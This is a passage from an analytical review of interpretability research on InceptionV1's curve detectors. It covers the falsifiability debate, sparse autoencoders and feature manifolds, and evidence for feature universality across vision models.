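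Even the strong test would be hard to interpret if accuracy barely changed. The other curve neurons and the double curve detectors might make up for a missing one, or the network might recognise clocks by their numerals. Neither explanation would mean that 3b:379 fails to detect curves. With only ten neurons, it would also be hard to show that the damage was proportional to selectivity. The test is good for measuring a neuron's importance, but other methods are needed to show what the neuron detects.

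### The thread's reply

Olah and colleagues had answered much of this charge before Leavitt and Morcos made it. They argued that circuits are falsifiable, because a person who understands a circuit can predict what an edit to its weights will do. For a small enough circuit, statements about its behaviour become "questions of mathematical reasoning". One could calculate the most that all the small, unexplained weights into 3b:379 could add to its value. That limit would be a stronger result than any sample of photographs, but the group did not publish one, and it did not publish error rates for the few edits it mentioned. The reply establishes that claims about circuits can be tested, but the group's published tests fall well short of the ones it described.

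The Circuits researchers objected to benchmarks because a method can be useful without describing a network accurately. This objection is compatible with what Leavitt and Morcos wanted. The strong hypothesis they called for is an empirical claim about a particular network that an edit to the network could refute, and testing such claims is the natural science that "Zoom In" proposed. The two sides disagreed mainly about whether existing work had already met the standard.

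Olah and colleagues also sensed some anxiety among interpretability researchers that others found their work too qualitative to be scientific. They replied that Hooke's discovery of cells with a microscope was qualitative too. The comparison is fair for the claim that curve detectors exist. Hooke's drawings of cork showed that cells exist, but the claim that cells are the basic unit of living things came from Schwann and others more than 170 years later and needed much more evidence. Similarly, good pictures of a curve detector can support the claim that the neuron exists without supporting the claim that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks.

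In *Interpretability Dreams*, an informal note written three years later, Olah (2023) returned to the idea that circuits could be an "epistemic foundation" for the field. He compared them to a program's assembly instructions, which programmers seldom work with but can use to check a claim about the program if they have to. He thought this mattered because it is easy to find support for a mistaken idea about a network. If an ImageNet model detects dog heads in one layer, the layer before it will have detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. A probe trained on that earlier layer can combine them and seem to find a "dog detector" that the network has not yet built.

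Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) addressed the same worry about probes in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, using ablation to check whether networks rely on the highly selective units that probes pick out. They presented the work as falsifying the causal relevance of such methods.

Olah agreed with Leavitt and Morcos that researchers easily fool themselves, but while they wanted a researcher to write down a hypothesis and then try to refute it, he preferred to start from the small parts without a theory and work upwards. Starting without a theory reduces the risk of finding only what one expected, but it leaves the researcher more freedom to decide afterwards what the parts mean. Checking a claim against the weights limits that freedom only if the check is complete, and for the curve detectors the long tail of small weights remains unexplained.

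### How the curve detectors measure up

*Curve Detectors* (June 2020) reports the distribution of activations, the responses to drawn curves in standard deviations, and the results of a blind labelling study, so the complaint that such work rests on pictures alone does not apply to it. Leavitt and Morcos advised researchers who show examples to say where those examples fall in the overall distribution, and the article does this by showing random samples at every level of activation.

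The researchers also tested a rival hypothesis by drawing angles as well as arcs. But they compared the two hypotheses by looking at heatmaps and did not score how well each predicted the neuron's responses. To score them, they would have needed two predictions for each photograph, one from the curve's angle and radius and one from the orientation of the edges alone. The difference in accuracy would measure how much calling the neuron a curve detector adds to calling it an edge detector.

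Nobody wrote down in advance which results would count against the claim. The effect is clearest in the analysis of the labelled photographs. Weighting the activations by how common they were gave an unfavourable result for the neuron, and the group then moved to contribution to expected value, the measure that produced the 55% figure. There were good arguments for the second measure, but choosing a measure after seeing the first result gives a researcher the kind of freedom that Leavitt and Morcos warned about. A choice made beforehand would have been more convincing.

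The group also left out a precision-recall plot. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, show why it would have been useful. They compared several measures of selectivity on units that other researchers had described as object detectors, including some in GoogLeNet. Precision, which is how often the object is present when a unit fires strongly, made units look far better than they were. The most selective units missed many examples of the object, fired for many images without it, or both. The images that strongly excite 3b:379 nearly always contain a curve, so its precision is high. The drawn curves give some evidence about its recall, which is how often it fires when a curve is present, but they don't measure it.

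Another limitation is that the labels and the sorted photographs cover only 3b:379. Starting with one neuron is defensible because the ten in the family appear so similar. But that similarity also meant the group could easily have checked a second neuron with a smaller set of labels, and they did not report doing so. Fel and colleagues later described the family's coverage of angles as coarse, which also suggests that a typical member tells us less about the whole family than it first seemed to.

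The group expected to understand the curve family in a week but spent months on it. They wrote that a complete investigation of ten neurons "would take a book". If every ten neurons took three months, a hypothetical but modest figure, 1,056 neurons in early vision would take about 26 years and all 10,000 neurons in the network about 250 years. Larger models would take too long to study this way.

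The researchers answered that they had understood the basics of the curve detectors at first glance, and that most families are equally quick to understand in outline. They therefore used two standards of evidence, examining ten neurons in great detail and relying on something closer to a glance for most of the thousands they considered understood. The months of work on curves confirmed the general answer that the quick method had given, but this is only one check, on a family the group had picked partly because it was easy to study. A better estimate of the quick method's reliability would come from choosing neurons at random, writing a quick description of each, and testing the descriptions as thoroughly as the group tested 3b:379.

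### One score instead of seven arguments

Most later research on circuits moved to language models and found a cheaper standard. Researchers choose a task, propose a set of components as the circuit for it, and replace the activations of everything else. If the network still performs the task, they call the circuit faithful. A common way to score this is

faithfulness = (circuit alone − everything removed) / (full network − everything removed)

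If the full network scores 0.90 on a task, the network with every component removed scores 0.10, and the proposed circuit alone scores 0.82, the circuit's faithfulness is (0.82 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.9. This score includes the baseline that Leavitt and Morcos asked for, and it measures the effect on behaviour, which the seven arguments left out. A computer can calculate it without anyone looking at a picture, so programs can search for circuits automatically.

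A single score has weaknesses too, because it depends on what replaces the removed activations and on the inputs. Morcos and colleagues found that setting units to their average value did significantly more damage than setting them to zero, so the same circuit could get different scores under the two procedures. A part of the network that matters only for rare images will look unnecessary in a sample that contains few of them. Using many tasks or procedures helps only if their errors differ, and the same is true of using several methods to study a neuron.

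More importantly, the faithfulness score doesn't measure what the components detect. A circuit that includes 3b:379 would get the same score whether the researchers called that unit a curve detector, a clock detector or nothing at all. Researchers can use drawn arcs and sorted photographs to distinguish between those descriptions.

*Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) shows that the two approaches can work together. The paper removed connections from image classifiers while preserving the activations of one chosen unit. For a unit that responded to both terriers and metal cylinders, it extracted separate circuits for the two kinds of image. When it instead split the same images at random into two halves, the circuits for the halves were nearly identical. It also examined whether a unit in AlexNet that seems to detect concentric circles relies on different curves for circles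 of different sizes. Pruning could identify the connections that the unit needed, but the description of it as a circle detector came from its optimised image and the photographs that activated it most.

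## Whether single neurons were the right unit

Leavitt and Morcos's strongest hypothesis about curve neurons included the alternative that a network may rely more on features spread over many neurons. The Circuits group accepted that such features exist, since it had traced one through the car circuit, but in 2020 it had no general way to find them. All seven of its arguments start with neurons someone has already chosen. By 2024 researchers could search a whole layer for features without choosing neurons first, and some used the new tools to study the curve detectors again.

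### Looking for features in any direction

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features from a long list. Let x be the activations at one image position, with one number per neuron. The autoencoder computes

fᵢ(x) = max(0, eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here fᵢ is the strength of feature i and dᵢ is its direction, and the autoencoder also learns eᵢ, cᵢ and b. Training reduces the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength of the features, which favours using few of them at a time. A feature whose direction points along a single neuron is that neuron, but a researcher who inspects neurons one at a time will probably miss a feature whose direction combines several.

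Gorton trained autoencoders of this kind on InceptionV1's five early layers. In mixed3b, the autoencoder covered the 96 neurons of the 5×5 path, where most of the curve detectors are, and had 768 features, eight per neuron. Gorton sampled ten positions from each ImageNet image, choosing strongly activated positions more often because most positions show background and produce small activations. Gorton also found that a popular copy of InceptionV1 handled one normalisation step differently from the original, which changed the model's behaviour significantly. Gorton corrected this, so the results apply to the network that Olah's group had studied.

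Gorton tested the learned features on the group's drawn curves and plotted the responses as heatmaps and radial tuning curves. Some features closely matched the known curve neurons. Others responded to curves at angles where that neuron family has gaps.

Some of the autoencoder's features were close to single curve neurons, which supports the original work because the autoencoder was trained without the group's labels and could have learned any direction. Other features responded to curves at angles between those that the ten detectors respond to most strongly, which counts against treating the neurons as a complete list of what the layer represents. Gorton described the paper as a very early report and gave examples that seemed representative, but no systematic count.

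### What became of purity

The double curve neuron 3b:359 was the clearest case of an impure neuron that the method could split. One of the three resulting features still responded to both angles, which Gorton suspected was a failure of the autoencoder. Two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty supported this. As the penalty rose, the highest activation of the double feature fell and those of the two single-curve features rose. However, a strong penalty could also suppress a genuine feature that overlapped with the other two.

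Another neuron in the same layer, 3b:376, responds to object boundaries and prefers fur on one side. The autoencoder appeared to split it into a plain boundary feature and a boundary feature specific to fur. 3b:379 could have contained a similar mixture, since almost half of its output came from images without a suitable curve.

Sparse autoencoders offer a direct way to check whether 3b:379 responds only to curves. A researcher could list every feature whose direction has a large component along that neuron and look at the photographs that activate each one. If one of those features responded to fur, the neuron would have a second function, but if all of them responded to curves, the group's explanation that labelling errors and noise account for the rest would look much stronger. Gorton's paper reports no such list for 3b:379, so the matching features support the purity claim for the ten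 original detectors only indirectly, and the claim still lacks its best available test.

Gorton had assumed that a feature would stay within one of the layer's parallel paths, and tested this in an appendix by training an autoencoder on all of mixed3b. Curve features were among those most concentrated in the 5×5 path, in line with the group's earlier finding. But even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight there, so a study restricted to that path misses part of every feature.

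For this reason, Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, trained sparse autoencoders on whole layers, from mixed4a to mixed4e. The results bear on how curves are used in later layers, though the study includes no new tests of curve detectors. Bozoukov found features for complex geometric shapes in the 5×5 path of mixed4a, which fits the group's view that abstract curves give way there to three-dimensional objects such as cup rims. In the following layers, the same path mostly held features for animals, including animals facing left or right.

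### Families without sorting by hand

Olah's group had sorted neurons into families largely by eye, so a sceptic could argue that the families were a product of the sorting. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) automated this step. A group crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns from transformed versions of the same image. Gorton used 16 rotations, each with and without a mirror flip, and recorded how the layer mixed3b responded at the matching position in each of the 32 versions. The crosscoder had to predict all 32 responses from the response to the unrotated image. Each feature it learned therefore describes how the layer responds to a pattern at each of the 16 angles, with and without the flip.

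Two features belong together if rotating or flipping one gives the other. To measure this, Gorton compared the two lists of numbers for every possible transformation g and kept the best match:

S(i, j) = max over g of cos(fᵢ, g · fⱼ)

On a map of these similarities, the features formed clusters that largely matched the group's families. An ordinary sparse autoencoder on the same layer showed some structure within families but much vaguer boundaries between them.

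The measure treats rotated copies as identical, so it would cluster them together in any layer that had them. But the measure did not create the copies or make the clusters match the categories the group had named by eye, so both findings support the family claim.

Gorton also compared each feature with rotated versions of itself. Curve features matched themselves only after a full turn, while a line feature matched after 180 degrees. This is expected, because a line looks the same upside down and a curve does not.

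### Why an autoencoder cuts a circle into pieces

If the layer has a feature for every orientation, it is unclear how many curve features to count, because orientation varies continuously and a list of separate features has to divide it somewhere. Researchers call a continuous shape that represents such a variable a feature manifold. For curves, it would be a closed loop in activation space, where each point represents one orientation.

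A sparse autoencoder can lower its loss by covering such a loop with many features. Suppose the loop is a flat circle and the autoencoder may use only one feature at a time. With N evenly spaced directions, a point halfway between two neighbors is 180/N degrees from each, and its best reconstruction misses sin²(180°/N) of its squared length. This is 50% for 4 features, 15% for 8 and 2% for 24. Adding features reduces the error while each point still needs only one. Two coordinates, one for each axis of the plane, would describe every point exactly, but both would usually be active, which the sparsity penalty discourages.

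*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) distinguishes two forms of this tiling. In shattering, one feature covers each region. In dilution, a group of overlapping features covers each region, and their contributions add up to the right point. The ten curve neurons show signs of both, because each has a preferred angle but neighbours overlap.

Fel and colleagues concluded that neurons and autoencoder features both give "a fractured view of a unified manifold". They called the large number of autoencoder features an artifact of the method, not a property of the network.

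The penalty alone may not explain why so many curve features appear. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained autoencoders on points from a simple circle and found that the loss kept falling slowly as they added dozens of features. When the points of a toy shape also varied in their distance from the centre, the autoencoders did not tile the shape and the loss soon stopped improving. Real curves vary in strength as well as angle, so the second case may be closer to InceptionV1, but Michaud and colleagues left open which case applies to real networks.

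The question matters beyond curves because each feature used to represent a common manifold is unavailable for something rarer. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, an autoencoder with 100 million features found only 3 million distinct ones, because most of the rest represented a single common manifold.

### One block for every orientation

Fel and his co-authors replaced single directions with blocks of directions. In their main version, the directions d₁ to d_b within a block are at right angles to one another, and the block's coordinates are

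z = γ · (x · d₁, x · d₂, …, x · d_b)

where γ is one learned scaling number for the whole model. The strength of a block is the length of z. At each position the method keeps the k strongest blocks, sets the others to zero, and adds up what remains to reconstruct x. The penalty therefore falls on the number of active blocks, and a block may use all its coordinates at no extra cost.

In a block with two directions, for example, a curve might have coordinates (3, 4), which give a length of 5 and an angle of 53 degrees. A fainter curve at the same orientation might have coordinates (0.6, 0.8), which give the same angle but a length of 1. The length measures how strongly the curve is present, and the angle gives its orientation. Because the coordinates can be negative, two directions are enough to represent every angle.

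On synthetic data made by adding up circles, spheres and other known shapes, the block methods recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of each hidden shape. An ordinary sparse autoencoder recovered about 53%, and the best possible result was 99%. The researchers built the data to satisfy the block methods' assumptions, so this test checks that the methods work when those assumptions hold.

They then tested InceptionV1 on drawn curves rotated through all orientations, as the Circuits group had done. One block of 16 directions stayed active throughout and reconstructed the loop as a single connected region. On the radial plot, the block formed one continuous shape, while the ten neurons formed a ring of separate petals.

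Part of this result follows from the design. Rotating a drawn curve through a full circle returns the network to its starting activations, so the responses trace a closed loop in any network. A single learned block did not have to hold the whole loop, but a block with 16 directions has room for all ten neurons in the family, so it could contain them without combining them into anything simpler.

### What the waves show

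Fel and colleagues split the block's response into waves, the first three of which account for 89% of the variance. Any repeating response can be split this way, so they checked whether the higher waves came from the network. When they kept the first wave of the input, replaced everything else with random noise of equal energy, and passed the result through the same block, the higher waves almost vanished from the response.

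The test rules out noise, but it does not compare the result with what the group described in 2020, a family of neurons with bell-shaped responses. That comparison takes one formula. If each neuron's response is a bump of width σ (in radians), the share of variance in wave k is proportional to exp(−k²σ²), whatever angles the neurons prefer. The last column below uses a width of 20 degrees, which is the only number chosen to fit:

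| Repeats per turn | Network's raw response | Recovered block | First wave plus noise | Bell-shaped bumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.6% | 58.9% | 65.6% | 43% |
| 2 | 25.9% | 18.3% | 0.04% | 30% |
| 3 | 16.8% | 12.0% | 0.04% | 16% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 7.2% | 0.04% | 7% |

The bumps approximate the network's raw response. The higher waves are real, but they are about what a family of ordinary curve detectors would produce. The block's own response is more concentrated in the first wave, so it smooths out some of the finer detail.

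The waves also show that the loop bends through about eight dimensions instead of lying flat like a circle, because each wave needs two dimensions and the first four waves make up 96% of the block's variance. Eight dimensions is only a modest simplification from ten neurons. Because of this bending, curves at well-separated angles produce nearly unrelated patterns of activation, so an autoencoder would need a fair number of features for them even without a bias towards tiling.

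Fel and colleagues wrote that the Circuits group had found curve neurons that repeat every 180 degrees instead of every 360, and explained this by saying that these neurons read from the second wave. This seems to misread the source. Olah and colleagues did report that some families repeat every 180 degrees, but they attributed this to symmetry, which fits line detectors but not curve detectors. Gorton found the same division with a crosscoder.

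Some curve neurons in conv2d2 and mixed3a have an echo, a weak response to the opposite curve, which is the closest the group came to seeing a curve neuron that repeats every 180 degrees. A second wave could contribute to the echo. But the detectors in mixed3b have no echoes, and bump-shaped responses like theirs still contain a strong second wave. Adding a third wave, cos 3θ, to the earlier example of cos θ + cos 2θ lowers its value at 180 degrees from 0 to −1, which removes the echo. So a strong second wave in the family doesn't imply that any neuron in it repeats every 180 degrees.

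### Neurons as coordinates

Neuron 3b:379 still fires for curves near its preferred angle, and the drawn curves, the photographs and the weights support that description. But the claim that the neuron is the natural unit for describing how the layer represents curves is now weaker.

A single neuron's activation can leave a curve's orientation ambiguous. Suppose two neighbouring detectors prefer 0 and 36 degrees, each with an invented width of 18 degrees and a peak of 1. A curve at 9 degrees activates the first at 0.88 and the second at 0.32. The first value alone could also come from a curve at −9 degrees or a fainter curve at 0. The ratio of the two values gives the angle because the curve's strength cancels out, so a later neuron with weights from both detectors can use the orientation.

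In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah proposed two ways to decide whether something is a manifold or a collection of separate features. The first is to check for continuity. If a model stored midnight on Tuesday at a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would favour a manifold. Curve orientation passes this test, since intermediate angles produce intermediate activations. The second is to check whether some set of one-dimensional features describes the manifold especially naturally.

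The neurons do better on the second test than Fel and colleagues suggest. The ReLU acts on each neuron separately, and each neuron has its own weights into the next layer, so the neurons are a natural set of coordinates for the network itself. Fel and colleagues attribute the tiling by curve neurons, like the tiling by autoencoder features, to a mismatched method. But the neurons came from training on photographs, not from an interpretability method. Several autoencoder features nearly coincide with neurons, which also suggests that the neurons' directions are not arbitrary.

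Taken literally, the claim about families is false, because ten neurons do not cover all orientations. But support has grown for the idea that the layer represents every orientation, and a block is very close to what the group meant by a family. This favors the family as the unit, with the neurons as coarse coordinates on it.

### What the seven arguments could have shown

The seven arguments could hardly have shown whether single neurons were the right unit, because six of them take single neurons as the thing to be explained. Even the hand-built copy by Cammarata and colleagues kept the original units. Agreement among these methods is good evidence about how the neurons behave, but little evidence that neurons were the right thing to describe.

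Joint tuning was the exception, and it gave the strongest hint that single neurons might not be the right unit. Each neuron in the family had its own peak, but the family's responses changed smoothly as the image turned. The data for the drawn curves held the same information. Recording all the neurons in a layer for each drawing gives the loop that Fel and colleagues later analysed, and the Circuits group only needed to plot the responses together instead of one neuron at a time to see it.

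The gaps were another hint that single neurons might be the wrong unit. *Curve Detectors* attributed them partly to the double curve neurons, which implied that information about some angles was spread over neurons with mixed responses. Olah and colleagues came closer to the later view by treating the ten activations as a single vector, and noted that some families have "holes" where a rotated copy is missing. A footnote in the same article mentions that one can analyse such symmetries with a generalised Fourier transform. The group had most of the mathematics for treating the family as one object, but used it to explain why the neurons' weights resembled each other.

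### The detectors as ground truth

The later studies use the curve detectors to check their own methods. Fel and colleagues described InceptionV1 as a setting with a "known ground truth", and Gorton treated the known neurons as a standard that new features should match or extend. This is a sensible starting point, because few features in any network have been studied as closely. It also shows that the 2020 work held up well enough for others to build on.

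But the 2020 work had shown that ten neurons respond to curves at different angles, not that one continuous manifold underlies them. It can therefore confirm that the block responds to the right stimuli, but not that a single block is the right answer.

Reusing drawn curves also risks missing a second function. If the original neurons had one that drawings do not reveal, a new feature or block could inherit it and still pass the test. The InceptionV1 analysis by Fel and colleagues relies on drawn curves, so it does not show whether the block also responds to fur. Cammarata's hand-labelled photographs would be a better check, particularly the ones that activated 3b:379 without an obvious curve.

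The same neurons can also be counted twice as evidence. Goodfire developed the block method, and its *The world inside neural networks* calls the evidence for curved structure inside networks "abundant and undeniable", citing 2024 work by Gorton as part of the support. If researchers validate a tool for finding manifolds on the curve detectors and then cite the curve manifold as evidence that manifolds are common, the citation adds less support than it appears to.

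An experiment on the network's behaviour would give independent evidence. Fel and colleagues called their analysis up to that point "purely statistical", then changed blocks inside an image generator and observed how the pictures changed, but they did not do this in InceptionV1. A researcher could keep the photograph fixed, shift the block's coordinates in InceptionV1 to those of a curve rotated by 90 degrees, and test whether the circle and spiral detectors in mixed4a respond as if the curve had rotated. Repeating the test with only the ten neurons of the original family would show how much of the orientation signal used by later layers that family lacks.

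## Universality across artificial networks

The seven arguments about curve detectors concern a single trained network, InceptionV1. An account of that network would be much more useful if other networks contained the same parts. The Circuits group claimed that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. This combines several claims, some with far better evidence than others.

### Three strengths of the claim

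The weakest version of the universality hypothesis, feature universality, is that similar features recur across networks. If it holds, InceptionV1 retrained from a different random start would also contain neurons, or directions, that detect curves. A stronger version, circuit universality, adds that similar weights build those features, so the new curve detectors would also have an arc of positive weights from earlier curve detectors. The strongest version, broad universality, is that features and circuits both recur when the architecture and the training task change.

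Networks can share features without sharing the circuits that compute them, because different weights can produce the same responses. Most of the later checks test only features, even when they compare very different networks.

None of these versions follows from finding correlated neurons. Earlier researchers had found neurons in different networks whose activations rise and fall together, and Olah and colleagues called this work highly suggestive but not definitive. Their example was a detector for fur texture and a sophisticated detector for dog bodies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 image patches include 100 with a dog's body and 120 with fur, and that 90 of them have both. If each detector is simply on or off, the correlation between the two is

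(1,000 × 90 − 100 × 120) / √(100 × 900 × 120 × 880) ≈ 0.80

That is a high correlation for two different features. A researcher could separate the two detectors with a few well-chosen images, since a fur rug would excite one and a hairless dog would excite the other. A plain arc separates a curve detector from a clock detector in the same way.

Comparing whole layers gives even less evidence about particular features. A common method checks whether the same pairs of images produce similar activations in two networks. Rotating all of a layer's activations can change what every neuron responds to without changing the distances between images, so two layers can match perfectly on this measure without having any neurons in common.

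Olah's group wrote that better evidence of universality would come from characterising several features carefully and showing that those features, and not just correlated ones, form in many models. For circuits, it would come from finding analogous features over several layers of several models and showing that the same weight structure connects them.

### What the thread showed

The thread did not meet this standard, and the group said so. Its evidence consists mostly of pictures of similar neurons from a few convolutional networks:

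| Network | Curve detectors pictured | High-low frequency detectors pictured | Depth of the high-low detectors | Fine and coarse components found in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | Yes | Yes | 33% | Yes |
| AlexNet | Yes | Yes | 29% | Yes |
| ResNetV2-50 | Yes | Yes | 29% | Yes |
| VGG19 | Yes | Yes | Not given | Not given |
| InceptionV3 | No | No | Not given | Yes |
| InceptionV4 | No | Yes | 33% | Not given |

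Olah and colleagues also reported a couple of low-level features in networks trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, and in plain convolutional networks they trained from scratch. They called all of this "anecdotal" and said they had not compared models enough to answer confidently. They suspected that universality was likely true, but did not know whether these low-level features were typical or exceptional.

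The depth figures in *High-Low Frequency Detectors* are close across networks, but depth is calculated as a layer's index divided by the number of layers, which is a coarse measure in a shallow network. AlexNet's 29% corresponds to the second of seven layers, and the layers on either side would be at 14% and 43%. Agreement between InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50 is more informative because both are much deeper.

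The last column of the table is the thread's main evidence for circuit universality. The researchers factorised the weights into the high-low frequency detectors of three other networks, as they had for InceptionV1, and each time found one component for fine texture and one for coarse, with nearly mirror-image maps. The method tends to produce opposite maps but not a split between fine and coarse texture, so the split is a real finding. The evidence covers one step of one circuit, in networks of different design. The researchers labelled the components using optimised images rather than the drawn textures they used for InceptionV1.

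Neither article explains how the researchers found the matching neurons or reports how many layers or networks they searched without finding a match. Presumably they looked through optimised images for ones that resembled the neurons they knew. *Curve Detectors* says that every vision model the group had explored in detail contains curve detectors, but doesn't give the number of models.

Someone searching a network by eye for a particular kind of neuron may find a match by chance. If one neuron in a hundred happened to look like a high-low frequency detector, a layer of 256 neurons would have a 92% chance of containing at least one lookalike. Finding a whole family by chance is much less likely, and the researchers reported that each network's high-low frequency detectors together cover all 360 degrees of orientation. For a version of AlexNet trained on Places365, however, they listed only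 three candidates and called them approximate.

Curve detectors from many models, including models trained on Places365, seem to show combing, a slight preference for small lines at right angles to the curve. This shared quirk is better evidence of feature universality than a shared appearance, because a neuron doesn't need to show combing to be identified as a curve detector. The group's rotation-equivariant network also learned its own version of the curve family, which further supports universality.

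The group began a single paper on the curve family, then split it into three, covering the neurons' behaviour, their circuits and a systematic comparison across models. Cammarata and colleagues published the second in January 2021. The third never appeared in the thread, although the thread's page on Distill still introduces *Curve Detectors* as the first of three articles. The thread therefore has no count of how common curve detectors are.

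### Matching neurons by their activations

Before the Circuits thread began, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) measured how similar units were across networks in *Convergent Learning*. They trained four copies of a network based on AlexNet that differed only in their random initialization. Each copy classified between 58.65% and 58.84% of the ImageNet validation images correctly. The researchers recorded every unit's activations on those images, then calculated its correlation with each unit in the same layer of another copy.

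In all five convolutional layers, many units had a counterpart in the other network with a correlation close to 1, while for others the best match reached only about 0.3. On average, the match was closest in the first convolutional layer and weakest in the fourth. A second similarity measure, which can also detect relationships that correlation misses, gave much the same pairs.

Comparing networks with the same architecture, data and task is the easiest test of feature universality, yet some features that formed as single units in one network did not do so in another. Li and colleagues suggested one reason for the poor matches. One network might use six units to cover the variety of human faces and another only five, leaving one of the six without a match. They also found that groups of units in different networks represented similar information even where the individual units differed.

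Curve detectors could behave like this. Suppose two networks each have ten evenly spaced curve detectors with bell-shaped responses 18 degrees wide, but the second set is turned by 18 degrees, half the spacing. On drawn curves at every angle, the best-matched neurons would have a correlation of only about 0.73, although both networks represent curves equally well. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports small differences of this kind in preferred angle between networks. Correlation therefore understates the similarity of families that divide the circle differently, while it overstates the similarity of fur and dog-body detectors.

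*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) describes a much broader comparison of eight models, including a classifier trained on labels, models trained without labels, one trained on captions, and three that generate images. The researchers generated 1,600 images, showed them to the other models and compared the activations position by position, so two units matched well only if they fired in the same places. They kept a pair only if each unit was among the other's five closest matches.

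Around 50 shared concepts typically emerged, including contours, colours, shading and parts of objects. Agreement on position makes these matches more convincing than agreement about whole images, but the researchers warned that some could still be spurious. In one picture of a dog with no visible tongue, units from two models both fired where the tongue would normally be. They may well respond to the same thing, but it cannot simply be a tongue. The study gives good support to feature universality across architectures and tasks, but it only partly solves the fur problem and didn't compare weights.

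Three of the four researchers who had introduced Rosetta neurons later asked what happens to them as models grow. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, compared vision models of 80 million to 5 billion parameters and language models of up to 30 billion. All the networks were transformers. This time each neuron had to be the other's single closest match. The number of shared neurons R grew with the average number of neurons x in the two models as

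R = c · x^α

where c depends on the models compared and α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. With α at 0.6, a tenfold larger model has about four times as many shared neurons, so their share of all neurons falls to 40% of what it was.

The researchers included the kind of control that the thread's comparisons lacked. They ran the same procedure on untrained networks and found very few matches and no steady growth. When they shuffled one model's activations so that the two models' responses no longer lined up on the same inputs, they found only 20 to 100 matches.

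A falling share need not mean that larger models have less in common. Dravid and colleagues attributed the decline to competition among features for neurons. In their model, a feature's importance is proportional to 1/r^β, where r is its rank and β is greater than 1. Each of the most important features has a neuron that represents little else, which makes it easy to match across networks. The rest share neurons in combinations that differ from one network to the next. The number of cleanly separated features in a network with N neurons is then proportional to N^(1/β), and an α of 0.6 corresponds to a β of about 1.7. The remaining features might also recur, but a search of single neurons would miss them. The researchers said that the shared neurons should not be taken to represent all shared computation, some of which may lie in circuits.

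If that explanation is right and carries over to convolutional networks, the neurons most likely to recur are also the ones that respond to a single thing, and so are the easiest to understand. Based on each neuron's top 20 images, a language model rated a larger share of the shared neurons as coherent in larger models, and a smaller share of the others. Curve detectors would then be an especially favourable case for the Circuits group, and their presence in many networks would be weak evidence that a polysemantic neuron like 4e:55 also recurs.

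### Shared features that are not neurons

Sparse autoencoders avoid the restriction to single neurons. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one for three models at once: DINOv2, which learns without labels, SigLIP, which learns from images with captions, and a ViT (vision transformer) trained to classify ImageNet. Each model i has its own encoder, which turns its activations A into a list Z of 6,144 feature strengths, and each model j has its own dictionary D of directions:

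Z = encoderᵢ(A⁽ⁱ⁾)

A⁽ʲ⁾ ≈ Z D⁽ʲ⁾

At each training step, the computer encodes one model's activations, then tries to reconstruct the activations of all three models from the same list of features. Suppose feature 12 is active when SigLIP processes a patch of yellow. Training pushes feature 12's direction in the other two dictionaries towards those models' activations for the same patch.

More than 1,000 of the 6,144 features fired about equally often in the three models. They did not necessarily fire on the same patches, since a feature could fire on 1,000 patches in each model without any overlap. The researchers therefore also counted how often a feature fired in all three models at once. The hundred or so features that contributed most to the reconstruction did so 50% to 80% of the time. Across all features, the share was much lower, at 27% of DINOv2's firings, 33% of the ViT's and 34%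 of SigLIP's.

One of the shared features responded to curves. The researchers optimised an image for each model to excite this feature, and all three images showed curves, although DINOv2 responded more strongly, particularly to large ones. They took the activations from each model's last layer, so the feature is not a direct counterpart of the early curve detectors in mixed3b. All three models are also vision transformers, so the comparison mainly tests whether features are universal across training tasks.

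The method also favors shared features, because a feature that helps reconstruct three models' activations lowers the error more than one that helps with a single model. Thasarathan and colleagues checked how many of their features also appeared in autoencoders trained on one model alone. They counted a cosine similarity above 0.5 as a match and found matches for 23% of features for SigLIP, 26% for DINOv2 and 38% for the ViT, compared with none for random directions. They concluded that joint training discovers features that separate training may miss. Joint training may instead create some of the agreement. The percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how often two autoencoders trained separately on the same model would agree.

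*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* came closer to the thread's own tests. The researchers trained a separate autoencoder on each layer of three vision transformers and labelled 6,600 of the resulting features by hand. They found curve features in the second layer of the transformer trained on ImageNet labels and tested them with drawn curves, as Olah's group had done. Each feature fired consistently for a particular angle, and together they covered the full range of angles.

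This is the best evidence that curve detection recurs outside convolutional networks. It supports feature universality across architectures, because the autoencoder was not trained to agree with another model. But the curve features are directions, so the result does not show that transformers have curve neurons. The features may also differ from their convolutional counterparts, because a transformer cuts the image into fixed patches and a convolutional network does not. One early corner feature in the same study fired only when the corner lay within a single patch.

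### A survey of 162 models

Comparing a few networks cannot show whether shared features are rare or common. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared 162 networks, including 99 convolutional networks and 51 transformers, trained on a variety of tasks and datasets. They used 22,248 photographs of objects and calculated how similarly each network's second-to-last layer represented every pair of photographs. They then broke each network's table of similarities into 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every photograph a weight of zero or more. One dimension might group pictures of food, and another pictures of red things.

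To score a dimension, the researchers paired it with its counterpart in each of the other models, measured the overlap as a squared cosine, averaged the results and corrected for chance. A score near 1 would mean that every model had the same dimension. The 8,100 scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated runs on a single model typically scored 0.84 against each other, so even the most widely shared dimension reached only 64% of the practical maximum. Untrained networks scored close to zero.

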